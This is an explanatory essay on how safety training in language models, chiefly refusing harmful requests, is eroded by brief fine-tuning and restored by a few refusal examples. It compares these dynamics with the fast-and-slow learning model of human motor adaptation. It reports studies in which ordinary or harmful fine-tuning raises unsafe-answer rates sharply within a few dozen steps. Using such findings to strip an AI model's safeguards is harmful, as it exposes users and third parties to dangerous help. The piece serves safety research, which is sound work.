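# Fitting fast and slow learning processes to safety behaviour during fine-tuning

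## How safety behaviour is trained in and lost

Safety behaviour is the behaviour a large language model learns from safety training, mainly refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, narrower dataset. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its safety behaviour within a few dozen training steps, and training on a handful of safety examples can restore it about as quickly. People adapting their movements to a disturbance show similarly shaped learning curves, which a model with one fast and one slow learning process explains. We don't yet know whether that model, or a related one, also describes how safety behaviour changes during fine-tuning.

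### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text and a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled way of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006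 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want and train the model, still by next-token prediction, to produce those responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the aim as following instructions and generating well-formatted answers. For safety, the pairs include harmful requests answered with a refusal. The datasets are small compared with pretraining data, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, still used 2.1 million examples.

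Preference training then uses comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then optimise the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves; *Alignment Pretraining* used 150,000 of them. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning, the previous stage, adjusts the model token by token, while preference training acts on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning, mainly to improve the model's skill in areas where answers can be checked. In this round, a fixed rule, such as a check on a mathematical answer,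 gives the reward.

All training after the base model is called post-training, and it is comparatively short. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training, including repeated trial runs.

The Olmo team released the model at every stage, so others could measure when safety behaviour appears. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The figure was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 5.3% after DPO and 3.9% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the change came in the first of the three stages. On AILuminate, a larger benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts, and the figures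 after the same three stages were 4.8%, 8.9% and 9.8%. Some of the safety gained was therefore lost during the developers' own training, before any customer modified the model.

### Steps, rates, decay and checkpoints

All these stages share one mechanism. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the targets. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate in which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one gradient step. With $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps and $L$ for the loss,

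$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of the step. Developers usually lower it from one stage to the next. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its later stages, with a peak rate of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the last part of base training, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning. A customer who fine-tunes the finished model at a rate typical of supervised fine-tuning therefore takes much larger steps than the developer took in the final stage of training.

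Weight decay adds a steady pull on the weights at every step, normally towards zero. If the gradient vanished, each weight would keep the fraction $1-\eta\lambda$ of its value from one step to the next, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Latif and colleagues used a variant that pulls towards the weights the model had when their safety training began:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \hat{g}_t - \eta\lambda(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}}).$$

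Here $\hat{g}_t$ is an update direction estimated from random perturbations of the model rather than computed as a gradient. In the experiments, $\eta\lambda$ was 0.005, so each update's contribution shrank by half a percent at every later step, and a little over a third of it was left after 200 steps.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. It may also include the state of the optimiser, which uses gradients to update the weights and often keeps running averages of past gradients. Two checkpoints can give the same answers to every test prompt and still have different weights.

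### How safety is measured

The usual test of safety behaviour gives the model a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a judge, nearly always another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The share of safe responses is the safe-answer rate. Many papers report its complement, the attack success rate, even when the experiment involves no attack.

Measured unsafe rates depend heavily on the judge and its instructions. For their repair experiments, Latif and colleagues told the judge to count a response as unsafe if it gives substantive help with the harmful request, whatever its tone, so a cheerful refusal counts as safe and reluctant but usable instructions count as unsafe. Other judges use different criteria. On SORRY-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 had an unsafe rate of 5.5% under the judge that Latif and colleagues used for their general audit, and 23.2% under the benchmark's own judge.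 Absolute rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a change measured with one judge and one prompt set is stronger evidence. Even those measurements are noisy, since the same Olmo checkpoint scored 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in another at the same settings.

A rate also saturates, which makes it less useful for studying dynamics. Suppose that a model can only refuse or comply, and that fine-tuning lowers its probability of refusing a given prompt from 99.9% to 60%. If the model always produces its most probable output, as in many evaluations, it refuses both before and after fine-tuning, and the test detects no change. A small further drop, to below 50%, then makes it comply. Latif and colleagues make the same point formally, showing that under this kind of decoding, outputs jump when the scores of two candidate tokens cross.

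The log-odds margin avoids the jump. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe continuation,

$$m(x) = \log \frac{p(\text{safe} \mid x)}{p(\text{unsafe} \mid x)},$$

for a prompt $x$. In the example it falls from 6.9 to 0.4, a large and visible loss, while the safe-answer rate stays at 100%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, computed a close relative of it: the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens, at the first position of the response. (These scores, called logits, are what the network produces before it converts them to probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities.) The price is narrowness. A margin at the first token misses a response that opens with an apology and then complies, so the two measures belong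 together.

### Lost in twenty-five steps

The finding that fine-tuning can undo safety training dates from 2023. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that a few harmful examples could do this, and that ordinary harmless data could too, to a lesser degree. The second case, benign fine-tuning, is stranger because nothing in the data trains the model to help with harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues further trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harmful prompts paired with refusals, using 256 examples in one variant and about 10,000 in another. Every resulting model gave unsafe answers to 0% of the prompts in HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and the rate of unsafe answers rose to between 60% and 86%. This fine-tuning took 25 gradient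 steps (five passes through the data in batches of 20), compared with about 2,500 for training on the larger safety dataset.

Training on forty times as much safety data gave rather little protection. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama model's unsafe rate was 59.6% with the larger safety set and 85.7% with the smaller one. For Qwen, the rates were 67.5% and 72.4%. A Llama model that received its safety training through DPO reached 67%.

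General damage to the model from the 25 rough steps may explain part of Llama's loss of refusals, because its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 14 to 16 points. Such damage cannot be the main cause for Qwen, which lost only three to five points on the same test although its refusals collapsed almost as badly.

How much safety behaviour a model loses depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA is a popular method that saves resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Using LoRA and the same 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues found unsafe rates of 11% and 24.5% for the two safety-trained Llama models, and under 3% for the Qwen ones. With 5,000 examples, the rates rose to between 17% and 59%.

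Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, are more sceptical that ordinary benign data weakens safety behaviour. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models with LoRA on 1,000 Alpaca examples and had a judge grade the responses to harmful prompts from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On the AdvBench prompts, the averages after 300 steps were between 1.00 and 1.13, so the models' safety behaviour had barely changed. Training the same models on openly harmful data raised the averages to about 4.6 or 4.7. Training on harmless examples that the model had at first tended to refuse gave averages of 2.1 to 2.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the change in behaviour that the data require, because training a model to answer requests it used to refuse can also lead it to answer requests it ought to refuse.

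The disagreement between the two papers is smaller than it looks. Both include results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without extra safety training, and when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, its unsafe rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. Benign fine-tuning can erase safety behaviour in a few dozen steps, but whether it does depends on which weights change, how much they change, and what the examples train the model to do. Fine-tuning on practical tasks has an intermediate effect. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, database queries and dialogue summaries, which raised its unsafe rate from 1.5% to 7.6%, 18.5% and 30.9% respectively. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the database queries through OpenAI's commercial service raised its rate from 0% to 12.4%.

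### Restored in about ten

These losses are puzzling because so few safety examples can reverse them. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to return their models to an unsafe rate of 0% after training on the 100 benign examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Zhang and colleagues used a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. Training on it for ten passes returned Llama 3.1 8B to 0% after each of the three tasks, and even after 100 harmful examples had raised the unsafe rate to 95.5%. GPT-4.1 also returned to 0% with ten examples, the minimum the service accepts.

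The choice of example mattered. In a test on an older Llama model, single refusals on different topics left between 0% and 16.4% of answers unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by searching a pool of 256. The repaired models might also refuse too much. They kept their performance on the fine-tuned task, so they don't refuse everything, but accuracy on database queries or school mathematics is little evidence of how they handle harmless questions that sound dangerous.

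Some of the safety behaviour seems to survive fine-tuning in a form that the safe-answer rate doesn't capture. When Guo and colleagues measured refusal and compliance scores at each layer of the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose higher. They also forced responses to begin with an apology, without changing any weights, and the unsafe rate of the Llama model with the larger safety set fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. This drop is weaker evidence than the layer-by-layer scores, because most models tend to continue text that opens with "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

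### One learning process or several

There are two ways to read such curves. The first is that safety behaviour has a single strength, which every gradient step raises or lowers at one characteristic speed. A high speed would explain why loss and repair are both quick, but this reading also predicts that two models with equal strength will respond alike to the next round of training, whatever their histories. The second is that safety behaviour is the sum of components that change at different speeds. A short fine-tuning run changes the fast component a lot and the slow one little. Safety then looks lost, but most of what the original training built remains, so a few examples are enough to restore it.

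Quick loss followed by quick repair fits both accounts. Telling them apart requires comparing models that behave alike but have different training histories, using a measure that does not distort the shape of the curve. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how easily such distortion can arise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights had moved in the direction that harmful training would take them. Early on, the weights moved fast while an automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. This pattern could come from a single drifting quantity that affects behaviour only past some threshold, yet a plot of the safety score alone would appear to show two phases with different speeds.

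Researchers on human movement have faced the same ambiguity. In 2006 Maurice Smith, Ali Ghazizadeh and Reza Shadmehr proposed that motor adaptation is the sum of a fast-learning state that decays quickly and a slow-learning state that lasts longer. Their simple model accounted for several effects that a single process could not produce. Applying it to language models is a hypothesis about the form of the dynamics, and apparently nobody has yet tested it by fitting the equations to safety curves. The hypothesis doesn't imply that language models resemble brains, since the same equation can describe otherwise unrelated systems, such as a discharging capacitor and a decaying isotope.

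## The two-process model of motor adaptation

Motor adaptation is the gradual correction of a practised movement when something keeps disturbing it. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift the view to one side, misses when reaching for a cup at first but reaches it again after some minutes of practice. Researchers usually model this learning one trial at a time, with each movement correcting a fraction of the error in the previous one. Until 2006 the standard models had a single learning speed, similar to the idea that safety behaviour has a single strength.

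### Learning to push back against a robot

In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) asked 14 people to hold the handle of a robot arm and move it quickly between two targets 10 cm apart. The motors were off during initial practice. Then the robot began to push the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed, a disturbance researchers call a force field. At first the push bends the hand's path. With practice, people learn to press against it by about the right amount at each moment, and the path straightens.

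The path alone is a poor record of what someone has learned, because people also correct a movement while making it. So on some trials the robot confined the hand to a straight line between stiff virtual walls and measured how hard the person pressed sideways. A person who expects the field presses as if to cancel it. The score is the fraction of the field that this force would have cancelled, so 0 means no adaptation and 1 means full compensation. The walls kept the hand within 0.6 mm of the line, which left practically no error to learn from. During a run of these trials, called an error clamp, whatever the person has learned can therefore only persist or fade.

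Each person made about 130 reaches in one field, 15 in the opposite field and then 95 under the error clamp. Seven people started with a clockwise field and seven with an anticlockwise one. The 15 opposite trials returned behaviour to its starting level, which is called a washout, and the first scores under the clamp were zero or slightly negative. The scores then climbed back towards the first field over the next 10 to 20 trials before slowly declining. They should have stayed at the starting level if the first adaptation had gone. Both groups showed this pattern, each in the direction it had learned first. Psychologists knew the effect from animal conditioning and call it spontaneous recovery, the return of a washed-out behaviour without any training signal for it.

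### Two states and one error

The explanation that Smith and colleagues proposed takes four short equations. On trial $n$ the output $x$, the compensation that a person produces, is the sum of a fast state and a slow state. The error $e$ is the gap between the disturbance $f$ and the output:

$$x(n) = x_f(n) + x_s(n), \qquad e(n) = f(n) - x(n).$$

Both states then change in the same way, with different constants:

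$$x_f(n+1) = A_f\,x_f(n) + B_f\,e(n),$$

$$x_s(n+1) = A_s\,x_s(n) + B_s\,e(n).$$

The retention factor $A$ is the fraction of a state that carries over from one trial to the next. The error sensitivity $B$ is the fraction of the current error that is added to the state in one trial. The disturbance $f$ is 1 in the first field, −1 in the opposite field and 0 when the motors are off. Under an error clamp, the error $e$ is 0 whatever the output, so the states change only through their retention factors.

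Both states learn from the same total error, and most of the model's behaviour comes from this coupling. If the fast state removes most of the error, the slow state has little left to learn from. If the slow state pushes the output the wrong way, the fast state grows in the opposite direction until the two nearly cancel.

The best fit to the averaged data gave the slow state a retention of $A_s = 0.992$ and a sensitivity of $B_s = 0.02$, and the fast state $A_f = 0.59$ and $B_f = 0.21$. Without error, the slow state halves in about 86 trials and the fast state in 1.3. The estimates for the fast state are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.43 to 0.76 for retention and 0.10 to 0.35 for sensitivity. The qualitative behaviour doesn't depend on the exact values. According to Smith and colleagues, it is enough for the fast state's sensitivity to be several times the slow state's, and for the slow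 state's retention to be several times closer to one.

Two features of the equations matter for any use outside motor science. First, the states decay with each trial rather than with elapsed time. Smith and colleagues chose this because earlier studies had found little loss of adaptation over rests of up to an hour but considerable loss over trials without feedback. They did not test it. Second, the two states could both be in the same synapses rather than in separate parts of the brain, and an arrangement in series, where the slow state learns from the fast state's output, can produce behaviour identical to one in parallel.

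### A worked example

If the first field lasts long enough, each state settles where its loss per trial, $(1-A)x$, equals its gain, $Be$. The slow state settles at 0.02/0.008 = 2.5 times the remaining error, and the fast state at 0.21/0.41, or about 0.51 times. Output and error must add up to 1, so the error is 1/(1 + 2.5 + 0.51), or about 0.25. The output settles near 0.75, with 0.62 in the slow state and 0.13 in the fast one. Compensation stays incomplete however long training lasts, because some error must remain to offset the decay.

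The output rises toward its final level quickly at first and then slowly. After one trial it is 0.23, nearly all of it from the fast state. It reaches 0.43 after ten trials and 0.61 after fifty, and continues to rise gradually after that. The fast state peaks at 0.32 on the fourth or fifth trial, then shrinks as the slow state accounts for more of the output.

Now the field reverses. The error jumps to −1.75, and the fast state swings to the other side within a trial or two:

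| Point in the schedule | Slow state | Fast state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of long training | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After 1 opposite trial | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| After 4 opposite trials | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| Error clamp, trial 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Error clamp, trial 3 | 0.49 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Error clamp, trial 8 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

Four trials with the opposite perturbation bring the output to zero, but the slow state keeps four fifths of its earlier value. Judged by output alone, the learner would seem untrained. Under the error clamp, the fast state decays within a few trials and stops cancelling the slow state, so the output rises to 0.46 even though there is no error to learn from. The output then declines at the slow state's decay rate.

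In the real experiment the opposite field lasted 15 trials, which lowers the slow state further. The same equations then give a slow state of 0.27, a fast state of −0.44 and an output of −0.17 at the start of the clamp, after which the output rises to a peak of about 0.24. The negative starting output agrees with the slightly negative scores on the first clamp trials.

### What follows for relearning, interference and unlearning

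Savings is the faster relearning of something that had apparently been lost. If the first field returns after the four opposite trials, the learner reaches 0.43 in one trial. A beginner reaches 0.23 in one trial and needs about ten to reach 0.43. Learning from the error contributes 0.23, the same as for a beginner. The other 0.20, nearly half of the apparent relearning, comes from the decay of the fast state left by the opposite trials, which would have happened under an error clamp too. An experiment that measures savings without a clamp comparison can't separate learning from this decay.

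Ordinary trials with no force erase savings faster than error-clamp trials do. Without the clamp, any returning output produces an error, which makes the slow state unlearn. With the fitted values, what remains of the slow state halves about every 33 no-force trials, compared with every 86 trials under the clamp.

Anterograde interference is slower learning of a task because its opposite was learned first. Suppose the opposite field continues after the output has reached zero. Over the next five trials, the learner's output moves only 0.09 in the new direction, compared with 0.39 for a learner with no earlier training. The fast state is already at −0.51, about as far as an error of 1 can hold it, so further progress depends on the slow state losing its earlier learning. After long training, a reversal should therefore bring the output quickly to zero, followed by a long period of little change.

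Unlearning can also be faster than the original learning. After only ten trials in the first field, the output is 0.43, and most of it is in the fast state. Five trials with the motors off then reduce the output to 16% of that value. After long training, five such trials reduce the output only to 48% of its value. Unlearning is then no faster than learning, since 48% of the distance to the plateau also remains after a beginner's first five trials.

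The length of the first training therefore has opposite effects on different measures. In the table below, the learner first trains in the original field. For the first three rows, trials in the opposite field then bring the output to about zero, which takes one trial after short training and four after long training.

| Prediction from the fitted values | Beginner | After 10 training trials | After long training |
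|---|---|---|---|
| Output after one relearning trial | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Peak output under an error clamp | 0 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Movement over five more opposite trials | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Output left after five trials without force | – | 16% | 48% |

Sing and Smith (2010), in *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, tested the third row by giving people between 13 and 369 trials of one task before the opposite task. Interference grew with the length of the first task and then levelled off, as expected if it depends on a slow state with a ceiling.

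The model also explains why people adapt to a weakened version of a field they have learned even faster than they return to no field, as Davidson and Wolpert reported in 2004. After 30 training trials, the slow state is at about 0.30. In a field of half the strength it would settle at 0.31, so it hardly has to change, and the fast state can make the remaining adjustment in a few trials.

### Why simpler models fail

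A model with one state can be written as

$$x(n+1) = (A-B)\,x(n) + B\,f(n).$$

In the single-state model, the distance to the plateau shrinks by the same factor, $A-B$, on every trial, whatever happened before. When the output returns to zero, so does the state, and the learner is identical to a beginner. Relearning then takes as long as the initial learning did, and the output stays at zero during an error clamp. Changing the constants doesn't alter this, because the model can't store any history that its output doesn't show.

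Two states do not guarantee that a model explains savings, the faster relearning of an earlier adaptation. In 2004 Yoshiko Kojima and colleagues showed savings in monkeys' saccades, the rapid eye movements that shift the gaze. They moved the visual target during each saccade, so that the monkeys gradually learned to make longer or shorter ones. They then reversed the learning and repeated the original training. On average, learning began about one and a half times as fast the second time. Kojima's team suggested two mechanisms, one that increases the size of the movement and one that decreases it.

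Such a direction-specific model does produce savings. Both mechanisms are active at the end of the washout and cancel each other, so during relearning one can grow while the other shrinks. But if they decay at the same rate, they keep cancelling under an error clamp, and the model produces no recovery. The model also predicts the opposite of interference, because after learning in one direction both mechanisms can contribute to learning the other, which should speed it up. Letting the two mechanisms decay at different rates would produce recovery, but Smith and colleagues point out that the output would then always drift towards the mechanism that decays more slowly, regardless of what the person learned first. This contradicts their data, in which two groups that learned opposite fields first recovered in opposite directions.

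The monkey data support the two-process model less clearly than the force-field data do. After half an hour in darkness, some monkeys' saccades jumped towards the earlier adaptation as soon as training resumed. Smith and colleagues interpreted this as spontaneous recovery that had happened unobserved in the dark. But the jump occurred only for lengthened saccades, and it did not appear when the target stayed still after the darkness. If decay had uncovered a slow state, its effect should have appeared in that test too. The error clamp provides better evidence because it records the output throughout.

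### Learning rates that change with experience

The model's constants never change, so savings comes entirely from what remains in the fast and slow states, and a long enough washout should eliminate it. Experiments have found savings even after prolonged washout, which is probably the model's best-known failure. A natural fix is to let experience change the error sensitivities.

Coltman, Cashaback and Gribble (2019), in *Both fast and slow learning processes contribute to savings following sensorimotor adaptation*, had 46 people complete the same schedule twice, with a five-minute break in between. Each session had 60 reaches without force, 125 in a force field, 15 in the opposite field and 50 under an error clamp. The break and the second set of 60 free reaches were meant to clear any learning left from the first session. People still compensated for more of the field on the first measured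 trial of the second session than they had in the first, but their later scores, including the size of the spontaneous recovery, did not differ reliably between sessions.

Coltman and colleagues fitted the two-process model to each session and found that the error sensitivities of both states had risen. Raising only the fast state's sensitivity reproduced the quick initial learning but not the observed recovery, and raising only the slow state's sensitivity reproduced neither. Several earlier studies had attributed savings to the fast process alone.

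Part of that disagreement comes from how the model was fitted. The earlier studies had fitted each person separately, and when Coltman and colleagues did the same, they too found a change only in the fast process. But many of the individual fits were absurd. Some implied that a person retained nothing in the fast state from one trial to the next, others that the slow state never decayed, and one that the fast state corrected the entire error in a single trial. Coltman and colleagues found changes in both processes when they fitted group averages, resampled 10,000 times. The model's four constants are hard to estimate from one noisy curve, and the fit is not very informative unless the curve includes a reversal and a clamp.

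### Conscious strategy and implicit learning

Another dispute concerns what the two states are. McDougle, Bond and Taylor proposed in *Explicit and Implicit Processes Constitute the Fast and Slow Processes* (2015) that the fast state is largely conscious strategy. Their participants moved a cursor whose direction the computer had rotated by 45 degrees relative to the hand. Before each reach, they said which of a ring of numbered marks they were aiming at. The stated aim gave the explicit part of learning. Subtracting it from the actual direction of the hand gave the implicit part, the recalibration that happens without awareness.

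The aim shifted quickly at the start, drifted back during long training and flipped when the rotation reversed, much as the fast state does in the worked example. Implicit learning built up gradually. The equations fitted the aiming data very well, but they underestimated both how far implicit learning fell during the reversal and how far it returned afterwards. McDougle and colleagues concluded that implicit learning has more than one component. The recovery in this experiment is also a weaker test than the 2006 one, because participants were told to stop aiming at that point, which removed the fast component before it could decay.

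Jang, Shadmehr and Albert (2023), in *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, found savings, interference and spontaneous recovery in people using their own laptops at home, so the effects themselves don't need a robot or a laboratory. (For the recovery they too instructed people to stop aiming.) They also observed competition between the two kinds of learning. People who had taken part in a rotation experiment at least six months earlier used more strategy than newcomers and ended with about half as much implicit learning. A simple equation described this. If the rotation has size $r$ and strategy corrects $x_e$ of it, the implicit part $x_i$ comes to a fixed proportion $p_i$ of the remainder:

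$$x_i = p_i\,(r - x_e).$$

Strategy thus removes error that would otherwise drive implicit learning. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* uses the same theory to reinterpret savings and interference. On this account, a measured change in implicit learning may reflect a change in strategy rather than in the implicit process itself.

Equating the fast process with explicit learning and the slow process with implicit learning now looks too simple. *Implicit motor learning within three trials*, a study of 143 people, found implicit changes almost immediately, before or alongside any explicit ones. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* reports that implicit learning alone seems to run on at least two time scales.

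Eye movements can be used to look for the two states without asking people about their aims. Orozco, Albert and Shadmehr (2021), in *Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades*, found that the decelerating part of a saccade adapted quickly and lost about 30% of its adaptation over a 30-second break, while the accelerating part adapted slowly and lost nothing measurable. These look like the fast and slow states within a single movement. After a reversal, though, both parts recovered by the same amount, 21% of what they had learned, whereas under the model the fast part should fade and reveal what the slow part has retained. Orozco and colleagues needed a third state, shared by both parts, to account for the data. A component can therefore learn at the expected speed and forget as expected over breaks without playing the role that the equations give it.

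### Inference about context

The most serious rival to the two-process model attributes recovery to inference about context rather than to a leftover state. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) starts from the observation that people handle many objects and surfaces that behave differently, and must constantly work out which one they are dealing with. In the paper's model, COIN, the learner stores a separate memory for each context it has inferred. Its output is the average of these memories, weighted by the probability that each context is the current one. When feedback fits none of the known contexts, the learner creates a new memory.

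Behaviour can then change because a memory changes, which Heald and colleagues call proper learning, or because the probabilities shift and give a different memory more influence, which they call apparent learning. In the 2006 schedule, the learner forms one memory for the first field and another for its opposite. The error clamp gives little evidence about which field is present. Since the first field was there on most earlier trials, the learner soon judges it likely again, and the old compensation returns. Savings arises because the learner has come to expect the first field, and interference arises because long exposure to one field makes a switch to another seem unlikely.

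To separate the two accounts, Heald and colleagues replaced the third and fourth clamp trials with trials in the original field. The two-process model predicts a brief effect. With the values from 2006, the two trials raise the model's output to 0.48, mostly through the fast state, and the output falls back to 0.29 within five clamp trials. COIN predicts a strong and lasting return of the original adaptation, because two trials are enough to show which context is present and the memory for that context decays slowly. In participants, the return lasted to the end of the 150 clamp trials.

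COIN also fitted better overall, by a criterion that penalises its two additional parameters, for six of the eight people in each group, with and without the reminder trials. Adding more states with other speeds did not fix the older model. Heald and colleagues then used the constants from their own participants to simulate Coltman and colleagues' savings experiment and Sing and Smith's interference experiment, and COIN reproduced the pattern in both. The groups were small, but predicting other laboratories' data without refitting is a demanding test. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* later obtained savings and spontaneous recovery from a simplified version, and the review *Structuring the World* credits theories of context inference with explaining when such memories arise and become active.

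The two-process model is still a compact description of how people learn, lose and recover an adaptation over a few hundred trials, but it predicts the wrong result for the reminder experiment. For a language model, the corresponding reminder would have to be a prompt or a very small amount of training. Zhang and colleagues restored safety behaviour with a single refusal example, but they trained on it for ten passes, so their result doesn't show whether the example uncovered something that fine-tuning had masked or taught the model to refuse again.

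## Translating the model to gradient descent

In the two-process equations, each state decays slightly on every trial and gains a fraction of the error. Gradient descent with weight decay updates every weight in a network in much the same way. The translation is exact only for a tiny linear model, but that model is enough to work out which of the motor findings ordinary training could produce. The mapping and the three worked cases below are original calculations, not published results.

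### Term by term

Take one harmful prompt and suppose that its log-odds margin $m$ is the sum of two parts. Each part is a weight $\theta_i$ multiplied by a fixed sensitivity $\phi_i$, the amount by which the margin changes when that weight rises by one unit. Training pushes the margin towards a target $f$ by lowering the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-m)^2$, and weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the weights. Writing $x_i = \phi_i\theta_i$ for each part's contribution, one step gives

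$$x_i(n+1) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_i(n) + \eta\phi_i^2\,[f - m(n)].$$

This has the form of the motor equation, with retention factor $A = 1-\eta\lambda$ and error sensitivity $B = \eta\phi_i^2$. For this loss, $\phi_i^2$ is the curvature (the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weight moves), so $B$ is the learning rate times the curvature.

| Motor model | Gradient descent | Where the match is loose |
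|---|---|---|
| Trial | One optimiser step | A step averages over many examples |
| Output | Log-odds margin | Every prompt has its own |
| Disturbance | Target in the training data | Benign data contain no target for the margin |
| Error | Training signal at the output | It has an upper limit and differs by token |
| Error sensitivity $B$ | Learning rate times curvature | It changes during training |
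| Retention factor $A$ | Pull on the weights when no signal acts | It is usually 1 or very close to it |
| Error clamp | Steps with zero gradient | Data without safety content don't guarantee it |

Retention is the part of the motor model that matches gradient descent least well, because weights barely decay during most fine-tuning. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models towards and away from safe behaviour with weight decay set to 0, so the retention factor $A$ was exactly 1. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned small bilingual models on one language, in some runs with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. At those settings, a weight with no gradient would take about 116,000 steps to halve, which is longer than the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. By comparison,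 the slow state in the motor model halves in 86 trials.

The pull can also be towards the starting weights of the fine-tuning instead of towards zero, as in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026). If those weights belong to a safety-trained model, the pull erodes the effect of the fine-tuning, and steps without a gradient would restore safety behaviour even with a single process. The recovery curve would distinguish this case from the motor model, because safety behaviour would return to its original level and stay there, whereas recovery in the motor model rises and then fades.

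The error also differs from the motor error. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability they give to the target answer. With only two possible answers, the error on the margin is the target value (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) minus the current probability of the safe answer. At a margin of 6.9, the probability of refusal is 99.9%, so another refusal example produces an error of 0.001, while a compliance example produces an error of −0.999.

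This asymmetry alone makes safety behaviour look fragile. In a single process with $\eta\phi^2 = 0.3$ and no decay, raising the margin from 0 to 6.9 takes about 3,300 steps, because each refusal raises it less than the one before. Reversal training brings the margin back to 0 in about 26 steps, and 34 steps of safety training then restore a refusal probability of 90%. A single process can therefore produce both quick loss after long training and quick recovery to a good score. It shows no savings, however, because the model also needed 34 steps to reach 90% the first time.

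Benign fine-tuning stretches the mapping further, because the error then concerns ordinary text and reaches the safety margin only indirectly. To first order, if a training example $x'$ produces an error $e(x')$ in its own output $g$, the margin on a harmful prompt $x$ changes by

$$\Delta m(x) = \eta\,K(x,x')\,e(x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla m(x)\cdot\nabla g(x').$$

The neural tangent kernel, $K$, measures how much a step that changes one output also changes another. Error sensitivity is therefore a large table with an entry for every pair of outputs. $K$ can be negative, and then learning the benign answer lowers the margin. All the weights that produce an output share its error, as in the motor model, but different prompts and tokens have their own errors. Much of the behaviour depends on whether a fast and a slow part share an error.

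### A shared error with equal retention

Let two parts share one error and have the same retention factor $A$. Adding their equations gives

$$m(n+1) = A\,m(n) + (B_1+B_2)\,e(n),$$

which is a single-state model, so there can be no savings and no recovery. If both parts start at zero, they also stay in the ratio $B_1:B_2$ throughout, and both are zero whenever the margin is zero.

With sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.02 and no decay, long training towards +1 leaves 0.94 in the fast part and 0.06 in the slow one. Two steps towards −1 then bring the margin to −0.08. Both parts are now slightly negative, so the slow part retains none of the earlier training towards +1.

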